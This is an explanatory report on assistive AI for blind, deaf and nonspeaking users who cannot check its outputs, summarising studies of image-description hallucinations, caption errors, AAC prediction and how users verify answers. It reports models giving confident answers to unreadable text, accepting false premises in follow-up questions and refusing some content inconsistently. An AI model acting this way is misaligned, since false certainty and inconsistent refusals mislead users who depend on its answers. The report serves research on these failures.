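# Aligning assistive AI for users who cannot check its outputs

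## What these systems do and what it means to check them

AI alignment means making an AI system do what the people it serves want. Much of this work assumes that someone can judge whether an output is good, but users of assistive AI often cannot. Blind people use AI to describe images, deaf people read automatic captions, and people who cannot rely on speech use predictive text to write sentences that a device speaks aloud. In each case, the person who depends on the output has difficulty catching or correcting its mistakes.

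### Three everyday uses

A blind woman photographs the label on a new box of tablets with her phone. An app sends the photo to a multimodal model, an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. The phone reads the answer aloud, and she can ask follow-up questions, such as how many milligrams each tablet contains. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app of this kind for two weeks, and participants did use it to identify medicines and confirm doses. The app ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. About 22% of its answers to follow-up questions contained a hallucination, meaning output that states something the image, sound or user's input does not support. Some were as small as a mix-up between 100 mg and 200 mg.

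A deaf man sees his doctor. His phone runs automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns her speech into text on the screen a moment later. She tells him to wait fifteen minutes after eating, but the caption shows "fifty". Engineers usually score captions by word error rate (WER), the number of words a transcript substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word in a ten-word instruction gives a WER of 10%, whether that word is "the" or the number of minutes.

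A colleague in an office kitchen asks a nonspeaking woman about her weekend. She answers by typing on a tablet that reads her words aloud. The tablet is a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the tools and methods that people use when they cannot rely on speech. A row of predicted words sits above the keyboard, and newer systems can offer whole sentences. She types two letters, sees a sentence close to what she had in mind, selects it and presses "speak".

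### The verification loop

In the verification loop, a user compares an output with its source or with their own intention, notices an error and corrects it. A hearing and sighted person who dictates a text message does this in a second or two by glancing at the screen and tapping the wrong word. Different assistive uses interrupt this loop at different steps.

A blind person cannot compare a spoken dose with the printed one, and a deaf person cannot compare a caption with the doctor's voice, because each can perceive the output but not its source. They can only check indirectly, by judging whether the output makes sense, trying again, or asking another person. Even when they know the output is wrong, it is hard to tell why. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes participants who blamed their camera aim or the lighting for the model's errors because they could not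 tell a bad photo from a bad prediction. A user who wrongly blames the photo may keep retaking it.

The woman with the tablet, by contrast, can read the suggested sentence and knows what she meant, so she may see an error at once. Her difficulty is correcting it. *What I Think about When I Type about Talking* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025) puts the typical speed of people who type with one finger, a mouse or their eyes at 8 to 10 words a minute, against 120 to 185 for speech. People who step through letters with a switch manage about 1.7. At 9 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes more than a minute to retype, and a pause of over three seconds is already awkward. She therefore has good reason to accept a stored phrase that is "good enough". *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author has used AAC full-time for over a decade, reports a similar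 problem with AI suggestions. Accepting one can be quick, while rejecting or editing it often takes disproportionate effort.

The listener might catch errors by asking "is that really what you meant?", but only if they know which words the speaker chose, and they can't tell that from a synthetic voice. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) warns that conversation partners may wrongly conclude that the AI, and not the user, controls the message. Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and credit the person with a tone that came from the model. The evidence for this comes from outside AAC. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion and were then given AI-generated versions to edit until these reflected their views. They changed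 the AI version only 23% of the time. Readers who did not know which texts were AI-assisted judged the writers to be more confident, more optimistic and better educated from those texts than from the writers' own. In a follow-up experiment, explicit warnings about these distortions did not reliably make writers edit more. Typing was presumably easy for most of these writers, so AAC users have at least as much reason to let a suggestion stand.

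What gets past the loop follows from a simple relation:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors noticed)

To see how much the second factor matters, suppose a system errs in 10% of its outputs. Users who notice 90% of the errors miss errors in 1% of outputs, while users who notice 10% miss errors in 9%. Developers would have to cut the error rate to about 1.1% to bring the second group down to 1% through accuracy alone. For AAC, the share should count only errors that the user both notices and repairs, because an unrepaired error still reaches the listener.

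The two factors also depend on each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100 answers, five are absurdly wrong and five are plausibly wrong, and that users catch only the absurd errors. A new model that removes all the absurd errors has half the error rate, but its users are left with the same number of undetected errors. A lower error rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of safety for users who cannot check the answers, unless we also know which errors went away.

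### Why the errors sound plausible

All three systems work from incomplete evidence: a blurred photo, a voice under the noise of a fan, the first two letters of a word. They fill the gap with what usually appears in such a place, an expectation they picked up from their training data. Bayes' rule, a standard result of probability theory, puts this compactly:

P(output | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | output) × P(output)

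The left side is the probability of a particular output given the evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the evidence fits that output. The last factor, the prior, is how likely the output was before any evidence.

The tablet example can be worked through with invented figures. The box holds 200 mg tablets, but 100 mg is nine times as common on labels of this sort. In a sharp photo, the printed digits fit "200" a hundred times better than "100". Combined, these figures give odds of about 11 to 1 for 200 mg, so the system answers correctly. In a blurred photo, the digits fit "200" only twice as well. The odds are now 9 to 2 for 100 mg, and the system gives the blind woman the wrong dose in a fluent, ordinary sentence. She can't tell from the sentence that the answer depends more on how common 100 mg labels are than on the photo.

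Older systems kept the evidence from the user separate from the prior. *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction* (2002) describes Dasher, a typing method in which users steer towards letters with their eyes. Their gaze provides the evidence, and a language model provides the prior by giving likelier letters more room on the screen. After an "h", for example, the vowels and "y" grow larger. Modern models have no such separate parts and learn the balance implicitly in training, so researchers have to infer it from the models' behaviour.

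In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested how eleven open image models combine what a picture shows with what they expect to see. They collected pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured the strength of each expectation by testing the model without the image, then degraded the pictures step by step with blur or noise. On ten of the eleven models, a clearer picture and a weaker expectation each made the model more likely to give the answer the picture supported. The two effects added up in log-odds, as prior odds and evidence do in Bayes' rule. Where the blur was applied at the resolution the model receives, the strongest blur cut the share of answers that followed the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points. Clearer pictures had the same effect on three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet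 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

Clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items, so the rule describes a tendency and cannot predict what a model will do with a particular photo. A good photo also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Even with undegraded pictures, the open models did so in only 64 to 82% of these deliberately odd cases. *NoLan* (2026) studied ordinary hallucinations and found that a model's predictions with and without the image were more similar when it hallucinated an object, as one would expect if the image had less influence in those cases.

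Speech systems behave in a similar way. When *HalluAudio* (2026) tested audio models on recordings with no intelligible speech, many produced fluent, specific transcripts anyway, though some acknowledged that they could not tell. Not every such error is plausible. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in one experiment. Whisper-small, a compact speech recogniser, inserted 51,797 words that nobody had spoken, and 86% of these insertions were loops of a repeated phrase. A deaf reader can tell from the text alone that these loops are errors. Qwen3-1.7B, a recogniser built around a language model, inserted only 1,353 words, and just 3% were loops. Most of the rest completed a sentence grammatically or substituted other content. Qwen3-1.7B is the better system by any ordinary measure, but a larger share of its insertions could pass for real speech.

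In AAC, the evidence for what a user wants to say is what they have typed so far. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) describes word prediction as ranking the next words by their likelihood in the context of the sentence. Until the user types the first letter of a word, the system has only that context to use, which works very well for a common phrase like "see you tomorrow" but badly for a private joke.

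Expectation is often useful. Captions would fail in any noisy room without it. Users also made about a fifth as many errors with Dasher as with an on-screen keyboard. Expectation becomes a problem with unusual content, such as a rare dose or an odd turn of phrase, where the likely output differs from the true one.

### Doubt, refusal and loyalty

A system can indicate to the user that its evidence is thin. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient, whereas refusal is declining because a rule forbids the content, regardless of the evidence.

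Abstention and refusal can sound identical to the user, and researchers do not always separate them either. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues coded an answer as "abstained" whenever the app stated that it could not provide the information. That category included cases where the app would not identify names or addresses in some participants' letters, although it gave other participants sensitive details word for word. The user needs to know whether the app abstained or refused, because a better photo may fix an abstention but will not fix a refusal.

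The principal is the person a system acts for, here the disabled user. Principal fidelity means serving the principal's own aims and meaning rather than those of the developer or a bystander, or the model's habits. Some of these habits come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Spoken messages also raise the question of authorship, meaning whose intention and wording they carry.

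### How many users report harm

The American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, ran the survey that comes closest to measuring the consequences. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally, 1,070 with a disability or health condition and 665 without. They could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language between July 1 and October 15, 2025. The researchers asked users of descriptions and captions whether the AI had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, August 2026) breaks the answers down by group.

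| Tool and group | Users | Reported a harmful mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, blind and low-vision | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Descriptions, sighted with another disability | 168 | 14 | 8% |
| Descriptions, no disability | 164 | 15 | 9% |
| Captions, deaf and hard of hearing | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Captions, hearing with another disability | 473 | 57 | 12% |
| Captions, no disability | 315 | 14 | 4% |

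The percentages here are calculated from the counts. Hanuschock and Silverman instead report 9% for the sighted disabled group and 15% for the hearing disabled group, perhaps because some people skipped the question.

People who cannot check the source report harm at more than twice the rate of nondisabled users for descriptions, and at more than five times the rate for captions. Being unable to check may not explain the whole difference, because exposure also differs. Among description users, 51% of the blind and low-vision group used the tool daily, compared with 9% of the sighted group. For captions, the corresponding figures were 54% and 20%. Someone who uses a tool every day has more chances to encounter a serious error. According to the report, blind users may also rely on descriptions for more important material, such as medical and financial documents.

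There is also a bias in the other direction, and it may be larger, because the harm is self-reported and people can report only the errors they discovered. One participant asked an AI for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. The mistake was obvious because ointment isn't chewed. If the AI had said to apply the ointment four times a day instead of two, the participant would probably have followed the answer and had no error to report. The undercount should be worst in the groups least likely to notice errors.

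Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call image descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but less likely to say the same of captions (50% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors. That is a reasonable guess, since a garbled sentence often looks garbled on the page, but accuracy ratings are opinions and don't test which errors each group detects.

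The deaf and hard-of-hearing group is also small. With 13 reports from 54 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 37% because of sampling error alone. The full sample was also well educated, with 31% holding a master's degree. The survey provides almost no useful evidence on AAC, because it reached only 27 users and asked them about the quality of their device's voice, not about sentences the device had predicted wrongly.

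## How AI image descriptions go wrong for blind users

A blind user takes a photo without seeing the screen, software turns it into numbers, a language model writes a description, and the user asks follow-up questions. Errors enter at every step. The model may invent something that isn't in the picture, misread something that is, leave out the detail the user needed, state a guess as fact, or accept a wrong assumption in the question. Inventions and misreadings are both hallucinations. Omissions and false certainty are harder to count, because every statement in the answer may be true.

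In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four multimodal models a blind person's blurred photo of a can of Great Value light red kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified the beans correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash described a can of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, with a blue Dole logo and a picture of several strawberries. Llama 3.2 90B got the brand right but misidentified the contents as tomato soup, and Molmo 72B described turkey chili from a brand called Honeysuckle Hill.

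### Taking the photo

Blind people can't check the framing on the screen before they take a photo, so they rely on touch, memory and whatever guidance the app gives. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans in March 2025, all regular users of AI descriptions. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part, and 54 of the 86 usually needed two or three attempts. Microsoft's app Seeing AI beeps to guide an object into view, while Be My AI comments on the photo afterwards. Many respondents found this feedback too vague to act on. One pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and that "how to deal with photos completely escapes us". Only six respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough.

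To measure how much bad photos matter, the researchers selected 1,859 pictures of household products from VizWiz, a large collection of photos that blind people took. Of these, 729 had no faults and 1,130 had at least one, usually blur, bad framing or rotation. They then judged all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right, so "grilled chicken" for a box of fried chicken counted as wrong.

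| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several faults | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All faulty photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

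Across the four models, blur reduced accuracy the most, cutting the odds of a correct caption by 88%. Bad framing cut the odds by 85% and rotation by 80%. In the researchers' statistical model, blur alone lowers GPT-4.1's probability of captioning an otherwise faultless photo correctly from 97% (odds of about 38 to 1) to 82% (about 4.5 to 1). A second fault usually lowered accuracy further, though by less than the first, and 59% of the faulty photos had more than one.

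The faults also cause different errors. Blur destroys small print first and leaves large letters readable, so a model may get the brand right but miss the flavour. Bad framing can remove the brand. In a photo of a box of Sprite Zero, the word "zero" was readable but the name "Sprite" was not. GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models answered Pepsi Zero. All four models also failed on a blurred, sideways photo of Mucinex, a cough medicine. Half of the "M" was out of the frame, which a blind photographer has no way of knowing. Three of the four models recognised the box in another photo, taken with the camera moved just enough to include the whole letter.

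Sighted people could identify every product in this dataset, so the photos contained enough information and the models failed to use it. The researchers left out photos in which nobody could identify the product. Such photos are common. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages were legible. With the rest, the best a model can do is decline to identify the medicine.

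Captions that left out a flavour counted as failures, just like captions that invented a brand, so GPT-4.1's 25% failure rate on faulty photos doesn't measure how often it invented details. The prompt also told the models to avoid vague language. That makes sense for getting specific details, but it may have led them to name a brand when the honest answer was "a can, brand unclear".

### Turning the image into words

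In a typical multimodal model, software shrinks the photo to a size the model can handle and divides it into small squares. A neural network called an image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. The language model works from these numbers and the text of the prompt.

Even a sharp photo can lose fine detail when software shrinks it for the model. Suppose a photo 4,000 pixels wide shows 40 cm of kitchen counter with a box of tablets on it. A digit 2 mm high on the box is 20 pixels tall. If the software shrinks the photo to 1,000 pixels wide, the digit is 5 pixels tall, and a 1 may be hard to tell from a 7. Some systems reduce this loss by also encoding enlarged sections of the photo. The user doesn't know what size image the model received.

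The language model then writes its answer word by word, and each new word depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written. This probably explains why Gemini's imaginary strawberries came with so much detail. Once "Dole" was in the text, a Dole logo and a picture of fruit were likely to follow, whatever was on the can. Molmo gave even more detail when it described a single-serve pod of lemon herb tea as a box of Land O'Lakes butter, listing a weight and the manufacturer's town and postcode. To someone who can't see the product, details like these suggest that the model read the label closely.

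The model can also leave out information when it writes the description, because it has to choose what to mention. Survey respondents rated missing critical information as the most frequent error, at 3.82 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Completely made-up descriptions scored 2.66. One respondent wanted to know the colour of a lipstick and got everything on the label except the colour. Another was told that a product was "beans", but not what kind.

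Like the reports of harm, these ratings cover only the errors that people discovered. Someone who wants to know a colour will notice if it is missing, but may never notice that a brand is wrong, so the survey probably understates invented and misread details. These errors can be more dangerous than omissions. One respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic.

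### Two weeks of photos and questions

Tests with product photos cover one task under controlled conditions, whereas the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded what people actually asked between October and December 2024. Its 20 participants were aged 19 to 75 and had all used AI description apps before; 13 were blind and seven had low vision. The researchers built an app called VisionPal, which worked much like Seeing AI. Participants took a photo, heard a description, asked further questions if they wanted to, and then filled in a short survey. The researchers encouraged them to use the app every day but told them not to base critical decisions on its answers alone.

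VisionPal ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers prompted it to begin with a one-sentence description that would be useful to a blind person and leave out anything obvious. They kept this description short to see what people would ask next. With each follow-up question, the app sent the model the photo and the whole conversation so far.

The participants produced 551 entries, 446 of them with a completed survey. The researchers compared the descriptions and answers with the photos and found no hallucinations in 505 (91.8%) of the first descriptions. Another 41 contained one hallucination, and four contained more. In one of those four, the app described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light. This was a large improvement on the researchers' earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model. Only 32% of the 316 descriptions in that study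 matched what a person would have said about the scene.

The follow-up answers were much worse. Participants asked 626 questions across 375 of the 551 entries, and the researchers judged that 549 of the questions could be answered from the photo.

| Response to an answerable question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
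| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

The two false categories add up to 122 responses, or 22.2% of the total, which includes questions that VisionPal never answered. Of the 468 answers it did give, 26% contained false information.

Questions about text and graphics were the most common kind and had the worst results. Of 156 such questions, 54 (34.6%) got false information, and the app declined another 28, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. Only 118 received an answer, so 46% of the answers contained something false. For all other questions, 17% of responses contained false information. The app did best on questions about visual features, such as the colour of a shirt, where 77% of responses were correct.

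Many of the text errors involved numbers, such as medicine doses, oven temperatures, cooking times and portion sizes. Digits are small, so blur or shrinking the image easily damages them, and the surrounding words rarely show which digit is correct. If a model misreads one letter of "paracetamol", the other letters still indicate the right word, but misreading the first digit of "200 mg" produces another ordinary dose.

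The researchers noted that when text was unreadable, VisionPal gave confident-sounding answers instead of abstaining. The 22.2% figure may leave out some of these cases, because it covers only questions that the photo could answer. False certainty would matter most on the other 77 questions, since any definite answer to them would have been a guess.

### Why the first description earns too much trust

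Participants rated their satisfaction with the app at 4.13 out of 5 on average, and their trust in it at 3.76, where 4 meant "trustworthy". Only 26 of the 446 rated entries received one of the two lowest trust scores, although the app gave false information 122 times. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one conversation could contain several false answers and some entries had no rating, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many errors did not affect trust.

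The low ratings typically came from people who discovered an error straight away by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. One participant asked VisionPal whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould on it. The app answered that it had no visible blue mould, but a friend nearby could see some. The word "visible" limits the claim to what the photo shows, but anyone deciding whether to eat the cheese would take the answer to mean it was safe. Without the friend, the participant would have had little reason to give the app a low rating.

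The first description is easier to get right than the answer to a follow-up question because the model chooses what to describe. "A white box of tablets on a wooden table" is true and useful, and the model can write it without reading any digits. When the user asks how many milligrams each tablet contains, the model has to rely on one small part of the image, even if that part is unclear. People also tended to ask follow-up questions when the description hadn't told them enough, so their questions were often about details that were hard to see.

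Part of the gap between 91.8% and 56.6% comes from the scoring. A first description lost no marks for leaving things out, but an answer had to address the whole question to count as correct. False statements appeared in 8% of first descriptions and 26% of the answers the app gave, which is still about a threefold difference.

Users can also partly check the first description. A woman holding a box in her kitchen already knows it is a box, and perhaps that it holds tablets. If the app tells her the same, she has some evidence that it works. But her follow-up question is about something she does not know, so she can't check the answer this way. One participant said she gradually stopped cross-checking the AI after a series of accurate answers.

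That would be reasonable if the app were equally reliable at both tasks. A user who finds 11 out of 12 descriptions accurate will expect about the same accuracy from the app's next response. If that response is an answer about printed text, the chance that it contains nothing false is closer to one in two. The app writes in the same fluent style for both tasks, so it gives her no sign that she has moved to a harder one. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training models to please human raters makes this worse.

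This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it directly. Participants rated each entry as a whole, so we can't tell whether they trusted the answers less than the descriptions. The sample was also small and included no beginners, and the number of entries per person ranged from 5 to 62.

### Questions with a wrong assumption

A follow-up question can mislead the model. Suppose the app tells the owner of the kidney beans that they are strawberries in syrup, and she asks, "How much sugar is in the syrup?" If the app sends the whole conversation back to the model, as VisionPal did, the model receives its own mistake along with a question that seems to confirm it. The model should recheck the photo and correct the error rather than make up a plausible amount of sugar.

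Something similar can happen when the assumption comes from the user. One diary participant, who was setting up the printer in his home office, asked VisionPal for instructions suited to a blind person on how to change the black ink cartridge. The app gave detailed instructions that mentioned built-in Braille markings, a feature that would have suited his request but did not exist, and he challenged the claim.

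Blind users can easily make a wrong assumption without noticing. For example, someone who asks for the dose on a box may not know that the label isn't facing the camera.

### How much newer models have improved

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, ran a broader test of older models in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. They first surveyed users, then tested twelve models on five tasks with images and video, including a new one on reading Braille. The models were weak in Braille, multilingual support and understanding cultural context, and they also hallucinated.

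These models, like GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are no longer current, so their error rates don't show how often today's apps make mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes on simple tasks, but they still make some, mostly with images.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The same five models averaged 86%.

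The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries and got 16 answers in a row right 92.4% of the time. If its errors were random, the second figure would be only about 70% (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It is higher because the errors cluster on a few questions, which the model gets wrong almost every time. This clustering improves overall reliability, but a user who repeats a question to such a model after a wrong answer will usually hear the same wrong answer again. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions that it got right only sometimes.

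Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudged positions, directions and paths, followed by miscounted objects. Reading text in images was also among the models' weakest skills, although people found it one of the easiest. More reasoning time did little to improve vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

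Models also still sound certain when they are wrong. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong responses, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. An AI judge assigned these labels, and a second judge found lower rates but the same order. The researchers did not label correct responses, so we don't know whether doubt from any of these models is a useful warning. Only 4% of wrong responses declined to give a definite answer. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise.

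These numbers don't translate directly into error rates for blind users. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes the test harder than everyday use. But AI generated most of the pictures, so the test doesn't reproduce the blur and bad framing of blind people's photos.

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared current models with sighted people on naming the object in a standard greyscale photo, and found that blur lowered every model's accuracy. Three frontier models lost about as much accuracy as people did, and no model tolerated more blur than people. This suggests progress since the tests by Garg and colleagues, where models often failed on photos that sighted people could make out. But the objects came from only 16 categories, and recognising a bottle takes much less detail than reading the dose on it.

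Other tests in 2026 did use blind people's own photos and videos. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open-source models can find the part of a VizWiz photo that answers the question. A model that names the right dose without locating the label may have guessed a common one. *VIABench*, a benchmark of videos collected from blind people, found that current models still struggle to give full support, especially when they must warn the user at the right moment. In live video, a late warning can amount to an omission, because a correct warning about a step is useless after the user has reached it.

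Many of the remaining errors are small. In 40% of the cases that models failed in *Humanity's First Exam*, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Errors this small are easy to miss for someone who can't see the picture.

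## How blind users check a description, and which errors they miss

Blind people have several ways to check a description of a picture. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 American users of description apps about these methods in September and October 2023. All but one were totally blind, some with light perception. All 26 used Seeing AI, and seven had early access to Be My AI. The software has changed a lot since then, but the methods don't depend on a particular model.

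### What each check can catch

Touch, hearing and smell are usually the quickest checks. They take seconds, require no helper and reveal nothing private. One participant could tell a can of beans from a can of corn by shaking it. Another heard an app describe something as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", felt the cellophane around it and knew it was corn on the cob. But these checks only catch an error if the real object feels, sounds or smells different from the one described, and two boxes of the same tablets in different strengths may feel identical. They also don't work for anything out of reach, such as a sign across the street.

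Checking a description against background knowledge takes just as little effort. Participants knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com", and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and noticed that it listed brands of tequila the bar didn't sell. *More Than Just Access* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a blind user caught a measurement error from knowledge of the subject, with no warning from the system. This check is weakest for unfamiliar things, which people know least about and most need described. It also misses plausible errors, such as when Seeing AI read the "10/01" deadline on one participant's work form as October 1st instead of January 10th.

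Retaking the photo helps when the problem was blur, glare or a label outside the frame. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* usually took three or four pictures from different angles. If the answers differ, at least one must be wrong, but the user doesn't know which, and even answers that agree may repeat the same mistake. Retaking is also slow. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. A typical conversation took three turns and the longest took 21, partly because people needed several attempts to get a usable photo. The app's responses were more than ten times as long as the users' messages, so each new attempt could mean listening to another long description.

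For packaged goods, a barcode gives more independent evidence. Another participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* scanned the barcode first, then checked whether the AI's description matched. A barcode scanner looks up a code instead of guessing from the picture, so it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the model. But the user has to find the barcode, and the product has to be in the database. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed one person who spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a local Mexican shop, and Seeing AI then failed to recognise it. An ordinary product barcode also doesn't give the expiry date.

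Asking a second app can expose mistakes that only the first one makes. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) recommends comparing different models' descriptions of scientific figures and asking colleagues, but calls this a workaround that doesn't fully solve the problem. The apps may disagree, and the user may not be able to tell which is right. One participant photographed a room and was left wondering whether an object was a clock or a hat.

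Agreement between two apps can be misleading too, because models often learn similar expectations from similar data. Suppose each app is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the second app is wrong in half the cases where the first is, both are wrong in 5%. The extra check also takes time and gives another company a copy of the photo, which may show a bank letter or a prescription.

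A sighted person can catch almost any visible error, including a plausible one, but has to be available and may see private information. Some people also don't want to depend on others for everyday tasks. Participants therefore asked trusted friends or relatives about important things and asked other people when it was convenient. One checked the colour of a shirt with the driver who picked them up. Another asked their father where to point the camera on a utility bill so that the photo would show the amount due but not the account number.

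Sometimes a user can test an answer by acting on it. One participant, who worked at a school, asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their office phone so that their family could call in an emergency. The participant dialled the number and reached the school counsellor instead. This was a good test because a wrong number did no harm, but taking a medicine to check its dose would be unsafe.

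### Whose problem a bad photo is

Alharbi and colleagues interpret these methods through "misfitting", the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's term for a clash between a body and its surroundings. A wheelchair user misfits a building with only stairs, but the same person fits one with a lift. Similarly, developers mostly train image models on sighted people's photos, so the models misfit the way blind people aim a camera.

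The concept of misfitting changes where we look for the cause of errors, though it doesn't tell us how often they happen. Some participants wondered whether they had caused the errors by aiming the camera badly. On the misfitting view, software for blind people should handle the photos that blind people take, and users have to check its descriptions because it fails to do so. Some users also carry more of this burden than others. One participant's shirt showed an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture, which Seeing AI described as an animal. Another participant could not read Korean text with either of two apps.

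Blind participants wanted explanations to begin with what the camera had captured and how to improve the photo. Most explanations of AI answers leave this out because sighted users can see what they have photographed. When users scanned a document, Seeing AI announced which edges were visible, but they had to work out which way to move the phone and how far. One participant suggested that an app reading a round bottle could say "rotate right" when words were cut off.

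Opinions on confidence scores were mixed. Some thought they would save time by using a score to decide when to find a human reader, and one wanted the app to mark the doubtful part of a document. Another asked how the app could measure its accuracy without the original to compare against. Others didn't want an explanation and just wanted the developers to fix the error.

Participants also wanted to question an answer, as they would with a sighted helper. Be My AI once called a participant's white cane a hiking pole and repeated the mistake when asked directly whether it was a cane. In *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind users of generative AI, some of whom wrongly assumed that corrections in the chat would improve later answers.

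### How many errors people notice

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured what share of errors people miss, which interviews can't show. They sent 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people, along with an iPhone running a test app called URCam. The researchers had trained the app's recognition model on 3,375 photos that blind people had taken of the same products.

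Participants picked up the products in random order and photographed them. URCam either named a product or said "Don't know" if its confidence was too low, in which case the participant took another photo. Once the app gave a name, the participant judged whether it was right and how certain they were. Each participant went through all 15 products twice.

The app was right 76% of the time, and participants noticed an average of 49% of its errors. The table shows the average number of trials per person.

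| What happened | Trials per person | Participant was certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct name | 21.8 | 90% |
| Accepted a wrong name | 3.7 | 84% |
| Rejected a wrong name | 3.2 | 76% |
| Rejected a correct name | 0.8 | 40% |

Checking removed some of the errors. By a rough estimate from these averages, about 23% of all the names were wrong, compared with about 14% of the names participants accepted. Feeling certain made little difference, since about 14% of the accepted names they felt certain about were also wrong. Their doubts were more informative, since about 80% of the names they rejected were wrong.

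Participants missed errors mainly because some products felt alike. Coca-Cola and Diet Coke come in cans of the same shape and weight. Diced tomatoes and chicken broth were easier to tell apart, because broth is more liquid. One participant had two cans of flavoured water, one apricot and one mango, and discovered a mistake only after hearing "apricot" for both. Someone with a single can at home would not have had that clue. Despite missing half the errors, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

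The 49% figure could be too high or too low for everyday use. Participants knew they were looking for errors, which probably made them more alert than usual, but they had to judge the app's answer without a second app or a sighted person. The share also varied widely between participants. URCam gave only a short product name, whereas modern apps give longer descriptions with more claims to check, which Hong and Kacorri suggest may make errors harder to detect.

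### When checking costs more than the task

Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because much of their content is text that blind people can read themselves. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people using AI tools with spreadsheets in sessions of about two hours. The participants used screen readers, which read the screen aloud and let users navigate by keyboard. Some participants analysed and charted inflation in 162 countries from 2013 to 2023, while others added formulas and formatting to a list of marks for 100 students.

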